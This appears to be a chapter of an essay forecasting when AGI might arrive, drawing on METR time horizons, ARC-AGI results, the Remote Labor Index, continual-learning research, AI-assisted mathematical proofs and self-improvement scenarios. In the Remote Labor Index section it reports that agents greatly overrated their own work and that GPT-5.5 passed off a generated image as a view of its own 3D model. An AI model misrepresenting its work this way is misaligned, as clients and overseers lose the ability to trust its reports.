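A model with a 27-hour horizon is not necessarily reliable for 27 hours. If s is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person just under seven hours. If the curve also held for much shorter tasks, its chance of success would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The horizon also describes task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

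Results also vary among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 models were doing so well that METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. METR then added harder tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

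To extend the trend, a forecaster chooses a target horizon H. The wait from November 2026 is then

doubling time × log₂(H/27).

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |

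Even if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the date depends on which row counts as AGI, and METR's measurements can't determine that. A working month might be enough if most jobs divide into month-long tasks. A career might be the right standard if people spend decades gaining abilities that they can't pass on through instructions. Fermi's team would have been in a similar position if they had measured the neutrons accurately without knowing that k had to reach 1.

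The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizons. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to each project, and an employee who already knew the work would probably be faster. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. At the current rate, a field where models' horizons are a hundred times shorter is two years behind.

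A forecast could easily include a delay like that if every field followed the trend. In the November update, METR also set tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but we can't use a horizon measured on checkable tasks to predict when they will be good enough at these.

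### Scaling and the three tests

Scaling gets a different result on each of the three tests of a known principle.

Scaling trends partly pass the test of whether known theory can pick out designs that will work. Developers can use a scaling law to choose a model's size and data, and to forecast its loss. They can't use one to tell whether a design will learn to judge a philosophical argument, and in 2022 they had no curve from which they could have predicted how much reasoning models would gain. OpenAI has some of the best data on scaling, but its chief scientist, Pachocki, has acknowledged that it has no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises, according to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*.

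Scaling fails the second test because it doesn't provide a list of tasks that would add up to the goal. "Lower the loss to 0.69" and "reach a horizon of 2,000 hours" are clear tasks, but nobody can show that completing either would produce AGI. Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical mass, but measurements could correct their figure. AI developers have no comparable figure for AGI. In an essay quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that intelligence produced by scaling "is not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that it was getting harder to tell exactly how capable AI is.

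The third test is whether a failure would point to a bad build or to a gap in understanding, which depends on the failure. If a large model misses its predicted loss, its developers can reasonably suspect a fault in the training run, and according to gw, OpenAI found and fixed such a problem. But a model can reach its predicted loss and still lack an ability that everyone expected. Its developers might then need more computation, different training tasks or an undiscovered principle, and they can't tell which from the scaling law.

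## Whether the abilities still missing need new principles

Developers can't use a scaling law to predict which abilities their next model will lack. Researchers who think something is missing mostly name the same six abilities, and Hassabis, LeCun and Sutskever have named all six between them.

| Ability | What it means | What systems did instead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Learning lastingly from experience after training, without a new training run | Relied on notes and long contexts until a newer model replaced them |
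| Long-term memory | Keeping what matters for months and finding it when needed | Saved text in files or databases and searched it |
| Learning from few examples | Picking up a new skill after a little practice | Did so within one context, after training on far more text than anyone could read |
| World models | Predicting what actions and other events will cause | Wrote rules and small programs describing a situation, or generated video |
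| Reliable reasoning and planning | Getting similar problems right every time, and keeping to a plan | Reasoned at length, checked the result and tried again |
| Original conjectures | Posing a question or theory worth pursuing | Mostly solved problems that people had posed |

Some of these substitutes may be all that AGI needs. Two earlier claims that an ability needed a new approach are now old enough to judge.

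### Two gaps that closed

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on multi-step school arithmetic problems. Scores rose with model size, but so slowly that reaching 80% seemed to require 10^16 weights, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% with far fewer weights than that.

The first big improvement didn't require retraining the model. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment, so it can't work through a long problem if it has to answer at once. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions in front of each question. The model then wrote out its own steps, which gave it more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. One large model's score on the arithmetic problems rose from 18% to 57%.

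Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way, strengthening whatever reasoning led to correct answers. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics exam, while o1, which had this training, solved 74%. Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

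Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles seemed a better test of whether something fundamental was missing. Each puzzle in the original 2019 set shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, and training a model on internet text hardly helps it. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the much stronger GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

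*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the competition organisers' December report, concluded that "new ideas are still needed to build AGI". Nobody had won the $600,000 grand prize in five months, which the organisers took as strong evidence that no solution to the puzzles existed yet. Later that month OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet's group has since made two harder versions of the puzzles.

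| Version | Early score | Later score | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 88% (o3, December 2024) | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, and more computation per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 3% (o3, 2025) | 72.9% (several models combined, by March 2026) | Better models, plus software that checks and corrects their attempts |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (all leading models, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | A new model, then better handling of its memory |

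Many of the gains on the second version came from the refinement loop, in which software repeatedly alters a candidate solution and uses feedback to improve it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this method the central theme of progress in 2025. It can be expensive; the system that scored 72.9% cost about $39 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

The third version is the set of small games on which Nvidia tested its memory software. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two later models also scored below 1%, at 0.43% and 0.18% respectively.

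GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from running the same model with different software. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the reasoning setting at "none", changing the software raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The rise from below 1% to 62.7% probably came mostly from the model itself, and the further rise to 99.9% came from better handling of its memory and past reasoning.

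This record partly supports both sides. Scale alone had barely raised scores on the first puzzles, so those who called for a new idea were right. But the idea combined two familiar things, reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and OpenAI must already have had most of it working when the organisers wrote that no solution existed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an idea has yet to be found or just hasn't been published.

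In 2021 nobody knew enough to say that reinforcement learning on reasoning would close the gap, or at what scale, and there is still no theory of reasoning that predicts this result. Researchers tried it, and it worked within about three years of Cobbe's pessimistic extrapolation.

### What Astra's games show about learning and world models

Astra's results are also the best evidence on learning from few examples. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

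This is fast learning, but the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals. Astra had also had an enormous amount of training before it played them. Sutskever complained that models need far more practice than people to become good at a whole trade, and an hour with a new game doesn't test that.

Astra built a kind of world model to play each game. It used a shorthand it invented for that game to write down where objects were, which control moved them and what it planned to do next. When ARC Prize also let it run code, Astra wrote one program to find its way through a maze and others for combat and moving patrols, and it used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

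LeCun has argued that systems need to learn world models largely from video. A language model writing rules for itself is a rather different solution, and it works well where a few exact rules describe everything. But a robot folding a shirt can't write down the position of every crease. LeCun's approach still looks promising for such cases, and NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model he helped develop. It adjusts itself while planning if, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

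Language models are improving at physical tasks too, at least in simulation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 64.9% on a test with simulated robots, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. Progress with real robots may be slower, because they break things and can't practise thousands of times faster than real time.

### Reliability and original questions

Hassabis complains that models are inconsistent because they solve hard mathematics and then fail at elementary questions. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that slightly rephrasing a question could cause such a failure.

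Errors can build up over a long plan, as LeCun described. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps, but if it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its chance rises to 82%. Developers can therefore make long plans work by improving how agents check themselves, without eliminating mistakes. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 working this way for days on loosely defined engineering tasks. Hassabis wants much longer plans, and Kantrowitz quotes his example of someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years.

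The ability to form original conjectures has the least evidence behind it. AI systems have settled famous mathematical problems, but people posed them. Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question was the hardest part of science, and that nobody fully understood how human experts did it. He would want several examples of real invention, such as a game as elegant as Go, before considering a system a candidate for AGI.

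Judging which mathematical questions are worth pursuing seems more likely to need a new principle than the other five abilities do. Developers could train a model on whether its proofs were right because a program could check them. They have no such check for whether a question is worth ten years of work, which mathematicians themselves may need decades to find out.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how the gaps combine in paid work. It introduced a benchmark of real freelance projects that professionals had already completed. The benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). A typical project took a person about 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200, according to Scale AI, which helped build the index. An AI agent gets the same brief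 and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. In Anthropic's table, the next-best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

Some of the earlier rise came from the software around the models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the July tests gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to act as a demanding client. The second agent helped because agents tended to greatly overrate their own work. Project managers have long used the same remedy with people, and it needed no new science.

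The published examples of failures are from the July models. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring, but with crude rounded prongs that no jeweller would deliver. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed model of a bathroom and submitted a picture from an image generator as if it were a view of that model. The AI systems also could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time.

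An automated judge was too lenient about such faults, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while people passed 6.3%. The judge would have had to open the 3D file and look at the shape to catch the fake bathroom, and agents were still poor at using that kind of software.

By the third working test, most of these failures look like bad builds. Teaching a model that a ring should have proper prongs doesn't require a theory of intelligence, and scores on computer use have been rising for two years. Agents also did about as well on projects that took people days as on those that took hours, unlike the pattern in METR's software tasks. This suggests that a job's length isn't what makes it hard for an agent.

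But every project in the index begins with a written brief and ends with a delivered file, so no agent has to remember what a client disliked about earlier projects. Even an agent that scored 100% might not be able to learn a job over a year, and most of the remaining argument is about that ability.

### Why new training erases old skills

When people train a neural network on something new, it often gets worse at what it could do before. Researchers have studied this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s, and a network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers

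w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, by a weight and adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 1 and 1. Now it must learn to answer 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The second weight has no effect on the new answer, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right but answers 4 to the old one.

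Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both right answers. Training didn't reach them because the new example didn't push the second weight towards −1. In a large model, the same weights contribute to many skills, and training on something new can disturb any of those skills.

In a survey of the field, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, sort the classical remedies into four families. All four can be tried on the small network:

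- **Replay** mixes old examples in with the new one. Training then finds 3 and −1.
- **Penalties** discourage changes to weights that mattered before. If the penalty counts as much as the new error, the first weight stops at 2, and both answers are wrong by 1.
- **Restricted updates** allow only changes that leave old answers alone. Here the second weight must fall by as much as the first rises, which also leads to 3 and −1. But the two lessons now fix both weights, and there is no room for a third.
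- **Separate parts** give each new skill its own weights. Nothing gets overwritten, but the skills can't easily build on each other.

Replay is simple and works well. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) reports that a model with two billion weights forgot a lot when it was trained on one computer-management task after another, but very little when the training included replay of stored examples. Hou and colleagues describe similar success with a model of ten billion weights, which learned from large new collections of text while replaying a small sample of the old.

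AI companies keep their training data and can replay it, so forgetting may already be mostly an engineering problem for them. It is harder to know what a model should learn from six months in an office, where nobody marks the answers and much of the experience is irrelevant or wrong.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Much of the recent work tries to reduce forgetting without stored examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to copy someone else's answers and may have to change its whole style to match them. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own answers. Of the many correct ways to do a new task, it tends to learn one close to what it would have done anyway, so less of its earlier behaviour changes.

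Reinforcement learning needs a score, and many jobs don't provide one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on demonstrations instead. One copy of the model is shown an expert's example and acts as the teacher. Another copy attempts the task without the example and is trained to bring its answer closer to what the teacher would have written. A single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

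*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that a related method scored 48.8% on a programming test, compared with 41.2% for a standard reinforcement-learning method, with slightly less forgetting. But six months later, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested that method and found it good for specialising a model but fragile for continual learning. Nobody had a theory that would have predicted which result would hold up.

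Other researchers let models change while in use. In test-time training, part of the network updates its weights as it reads, so it can store information from a long document there instead of keeping the whole text in its context. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues as a major turning point. In that paper, a model with 27 billion weights edits itself. The researchers tested whether a deliberately damaged model could repair itself, and such a repair is impressive but quite far from learning a profession.

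### Whether workarounds are enough

Developers might not need to solve continual learning if they can get the same results another way. The simplest is a very long context, which Amodei favours. Hou and colleagues think this will hit a limit, because even a million-token window eventually fills up and models don't use every part of a long text equally well. Software can summarise the older material, but a summary may leave out the reason for a choice, and the agent may then reverse that decision.

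Stored notes last longer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested how much they help Mistral Large on 97 tasks without changing the model's weights.

| What the model could read | Success on a single attempt | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Notes from its own experience | 10.3% | 3.1% |
| Notes from instruction | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Notes made by a stronger model | 28.9% | 9.3% |

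The model's own notes helped it succeed more often but not more consistently. It also lost some of what it had learned, still solving 88% of the tasks it had learned from experience but only 65% of those it had learned from instruction. A stronger model wrote much more useful notes, so this workaround may improve as models do, without any advance in continual learning.

The third workaround is to retrain often. If a company releases a new model every three months and training takes one month, a lesson reaches the model after two and a half months on average. That is slower than an employee would learn it but faster than a profession would, and every copy of the model gets the lesson at once. Frequent retraining suits general knowledge much better than one firm's private habits, which the firm may not want in anybody else's model.

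Hou and colleagues describe three positions on whether all this is enough. Some researchers think continual learning is essential because the world keeps changing after training ends. Others go further and call its absence the main obstacle to AGI. A third group calls it a systems problem, and expects models with enough memory, search and computation to behave as if they were learning. Hou and colleagues accept that notes and tools partly substitute for continual learning, but object that people still maintain much of this by hand, and that notes made for one project transfer badly to another.

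The objection about transfer matters more. AGI is defined here as software that can do the work, so a lesson can be stored in the model's weights or in a file, but it matters if a system with five years of notes still behaves like a clever newcomer who has read them. The evidence so far suggests that it would, although the test with Mistral Large used a much weaker model than the best of late 2026, and nobody has published a year-long trial of the stronger models.

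Continual learning therefore seems closest to a case where practice is ahead of theory. Unlike alchemists, researchers have several methods that partly work, but they can't predict which combination would let a model learn a job.

### What the closed gaps imply for the open ones

Optimists can point out that developers have repeatedly supplied abilities that critics said AI systems lacked. Sceptics can reply that the easy gaps close first. Suppose AI lacked ten abilities in 2020, of which seven needed only better training and three needed an unknown principle. If developers have since supplied five of the seven, three of the five still missing need an unknown principle. The share that needs one has risen from 30% to 60%, even though developers have made steady progress.

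The sceptic's argument is sound, but it assumes there were three hard abilities to begin with, and each success is also some evidence that there were fewer. Sceptics have also been poor at picking out the hard abilities. Multi-step reasoning and the ARC puzzles were among their favourite candidates, so it would be a mistake to trust their judgement completely about continual learning.

The way earlier gaps closed is a little better as a guide than either. In mathematics and the ARC puzzles, a program could score every attempt within minutes, so developers could run a huge number of trials and keep what worked. They can mostly do the same for reliable reasoning, learning from few examples and world models in simulation. Scores on all three rose sharply in 2026, and the same method will probably close these gaps too.

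Continual learning and long-term memory are slower to test, because the results appear only after long periods of work. Developers can shorten the wait by simulating a job at high speed, if they can make the simulation realistic enough. The only decisive test of an original conjecture is to wait and see what other scientists make of it. Of the six abilities, making original conjectures is the most likely to need a principle that trial and error can't supply.

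## Whether AI systems can supply the missing science

Science-limited goals have often taken a long time because a small number of people had to find the right idea. If AI systems can make discoveries, AGI might not take long even if it needs a principle that nobody has found yet.

Money would also matter more than it did in 1932, when no amount of it could have bought an atomic bomb. An AI company can buy computation and have its models use it to look for ideas. More computation allows more trials a year, which shortens a search by trial and error.

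Anthropic gave an example of this in 2026, when a research version of its model Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. The second attempt led to the new bound but did not prove the hypothesis.

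More trials are not always enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after AGI, points out that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess. Breakthroughs come from searching more cleverly, which raises each trial's chance of success. Whether AI systems can supply the missing science therefore depends a lot on how well they choose what to try, and on whether they can do so in both mathematics and research on intelligence.

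### Proofs of open problems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for that count is off by at most about 1.1 million. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

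Mathematicians had expected this problem to need new ideas. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Tao later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The proof seems closer to a new connection by Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he figured out where to apply them to the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances behind the proof covers less than six weeks, starting with an OpenAI result on 6 October.

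Mathematicians used to settle about one in 170 open conjectures each year, but in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Historical rates of discovery did not predict this, and any AGI forecast based on how long people took to make past discoveries could be wrong in the same way.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, thinks people have read too much into the proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that current AI could not have found it alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. He also notes that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but abandoned it after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*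 (Romero, 2026).

Marcus is right about the guidance. The lack of understanding would be a serious problem if AGI required a theory that engineers could use to design it, but less of a problem if AGI required only a method that works, because a computer can run a method that nobody understands.

### An algorithm found without human help

A few weeks earlier, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with much less human involvement. The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. You have n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. There are faster methods, but the hypothesis was that in the worst case every method needs at least

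2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method that beats this limit for every c, once n is large enough. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million word fragments, about as much text as a hundred long novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's web page lists human understanding of it as "some parts". An internal OpenAI model reached a similar result independently.

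This algorithm is closer to what AGI might need than a proof would be, because a new way of learning would also be an algorithm. Many results in computer science relied on the hypothesis being true, so the discovery is some evidence that a model can find something experts did not expect.

But the model could prove that its algorithm worked, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a learning method will lead to general intelligence, so researchers would have to train a system and see what it can do. The method would also have to work on a machine that somebody can build, which refuting the hypothesis did not require. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. It therefore gives no speed-up on any puzzle that fits in a computer.

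### Experiments on AI itself

The most direct evidence comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measures the last two.

TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or fine-tuning an existing one. The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports back. The coding agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model could not score higher just by programming better. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip.

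For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budget but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model took 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

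Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its real advantage could be small. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

If a model's multiplier were the same for every experiment on the way to a discovery, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the computing time for those experiments by more than half. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that improving research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the tasks represent frontier research and that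 the trend will continue.

Another of their results points to slower progress. Models were reaching the experts' results much sooner, but if we ignore how much computation they used, their final scores relative to the experts' had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. In the search for a missing principle, the final score probably matters more than the speed, since nobody has yet reached the score that would count as success.

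The tasks also had a fixed problem and quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to check, and acknowledge that this may overstate progress. Finding a better mixture of training data is useful, but developers already know how to look for that sort of improvement.

### Choosing the question

People chose the questions in most of these cases. Riemann posed his hypothesis 167 years before the proof, computer scientists had already stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks. A research programme on intelligence also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, and models are worse at this than at answering questions they are given.

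Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE to measure this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers compared them in pairs. The benchmark has 92 of these comparisons. Human researchers agreed with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. Because even experienced people often disagree about which proposal is better, it is hard to score a model's judgement precisely.

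*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents in four areas of computer science, including world models and automated research, with the papers that people published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the papers' standard. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a community was working on, but worse at turning them into the specific approaches that people went on to pursue.

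These tests score a model by how closely its answers match people's, which is a reasonable way to measure ordinary research judgement but a poor way to spot a missing principle. Few physicists in 1937 would have recommended looking for nuclei that split in two, so a model would have scored badly for proposing it. These benchmarks might also count a new principle of intelligence as a mistake if a model proposed one today.

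A developer could try to avoid the problem by scoring a question by what it leads to, but that is slow because other researchers have to try a new concept on problems its inventor had not considered. Developers therefore have far fewer examples of good questions to train on than of correct proofs.

Models that acquire good judgement may also lose it. *Research is exploration*, a forum comment, argues that research taste comes from seeing how experiments turn out, and goes out of date as a field moves into unfamiliar territory. If so, a model trained on the whole history of AI research could choose well among variations on present methods but badly among new methods until it had run enough experiments with them.

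### Self-improvement and paradigm shifts

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In a November interview, he credited self-improvement for the recent leap in its Gemini models and their faster releases (Stephen Morris, *Google DeepMind chief says recent leap in AI capabilities is from self-improvement*, Financial Times, 2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors.

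It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Kavukcuoglu did not say how much faster the work had gone, and debugging is very different from discovering a principle. In the same interview he gave a more ordinary explanation, that the company had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier and they had gradually produced results. He also had reason to sound confident, because a month before, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after investors reacted warily to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year.

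Genewein and colleagues distinguish self-improvement from paradigm shifts, which they define as dramatic changes in how AI works, such as a completely new network design or way of training. They class continual learning and better memory as evolutions of the current approach, because many researchers are already working on them. They think AGI will require some of these evolutions, and report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough without them.

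Self-improvement is a process in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed up the research further. The result could be a series of small improvements or a paradigm shift.

| | Paradigm shift | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The basic design or way of training | The speed of research, as AI does more of it |
| Why it is hard to forecast | Nobody knows what the new idea will be | Forecasters have no past case to fit a model to |
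| What could slow it | Nobody finds the idea, or the new approach brings bottlenecks of its own | Limits on computation, data or experiments |

If AI systems only get better at improving the present approach, developers will reach its limits sooner but won't necessarily get past them. Reaching them sooner might still help, because Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for a new paradigm once the current one stops improving.

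Self-improvement could in theory be extremely fast. Suppose AI systems double the capability of AI in a year, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings is then less than

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years.

Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and doubt it could last. Physical systems usually run into limits long before that point, so growth flattens into an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows when that would happen to AI research.

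Training runs are one likely limit. If each doubling also requires a fixed three-month training run, ten doublings take about four and a half years instead of just under two. After the first few doublings, almost all the time goes into training. Better algorithms could shorten the runs, but developers might prefer to use the savings to train a larger model.

Chips are another limit. Kavukcuoglu described part of his job as settling disputes within Google over its scarce AI chips. Even a company with plenty of chips can't always use them to save time. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a bigger cluster lets researchers run more experiments in each round, whereas more time gives them more rounds to learn from. If discovering a principle takes twenty experiments, each based on the one before, extra chips won't let researchers run all twenty at once.

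### A fivefold speed-up

How much this would shorten the wait for AGI depends on which steps AI can speed up. Suppose AGI needs three discoveries like those in the earlier example, and that without AI each would take people ten years on average, or thirty years in total.

If AI systems make each discovery five times as fast, the average wait for each falls to two years and the average total to six. The standard deviation of the total falls from 17.3 years to 3.5. A forecaster who expects AI to do the research can therefore give an earlier date and a narrower range of years while still believing that AGI is science-limited.

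After the discoveries, somebody has to build the system. Suppose this takes two years for data centres, chips and a very large training run, and no discovery shortens it. The chance of finishing within t years is zero until year two, and from then on it is

1 − e^(−(t−2)/2) × (1 + (t−2)/2 + ((t−2)/2)²/2).

| Situation | Average time | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
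| Three discoveries, people alone | 30 years | 1% | 8% |
| Discoveries five times as fast | 6 years | 46% | 88% |
| The same, plus a two-year build | 8 years | 19% | 76% |
| The same build, but AI speeds up only two of the three discoveries | 16 years | 5% | 33% |

The build adds only two years to the average, but it cuts the chance of AGI within five years by more than half. It also limits the gain from faster discovery. People alone would take 32 years on average, including the build, so a fivefold speed-up in discovery makes the whole project only four times as fast. If AI made every discovery instantly, the project would still take two years.

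A single discovery that AI can't speed up makes a much bigger difference. In the last row, one discovery still takes ten years on average, which raises the average total from eight years to sixteen. The standard deviation rises to more than ten years, nearly all of it from that one discovery. If two of the missing principles are easy to test and the third depends on choosing an unusual question, the forecast will depend mostly on the third.

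The fivefold figure is only an illustration. TasteVal's figure of 2.3 applies to short experiments with clear scores, and nobody has measured how much faster AI systems would find a principle that people have failed to find.

### Whether the argument is circular

Some people may object that this argument is circular. If AGI needs a missing principle, present AI systems are not general, and a system that isn't general may be unable to find that principle.

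Tools often help people make discoveries without having the ability being explained, although the objection assumes that a discoverer needs that ability. Biologists could not have seen bacteria without microscopes, which have no understanding of infection. Williams suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, and that models might solve the hardest mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. But AI research involves a lot of mathematics and programming, so a system that is excellent at both and poor at most other work might still find a better way for networks to learn.

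Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the methods behind the proof should work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better. If he is right, AI systems could find a method for an ability they lack, as long as someone can write a good test for it. For example, developers could simulate months of office work and score a system on how much it learned. The system searching for the method wouldn't need to be able to learn a job itself.

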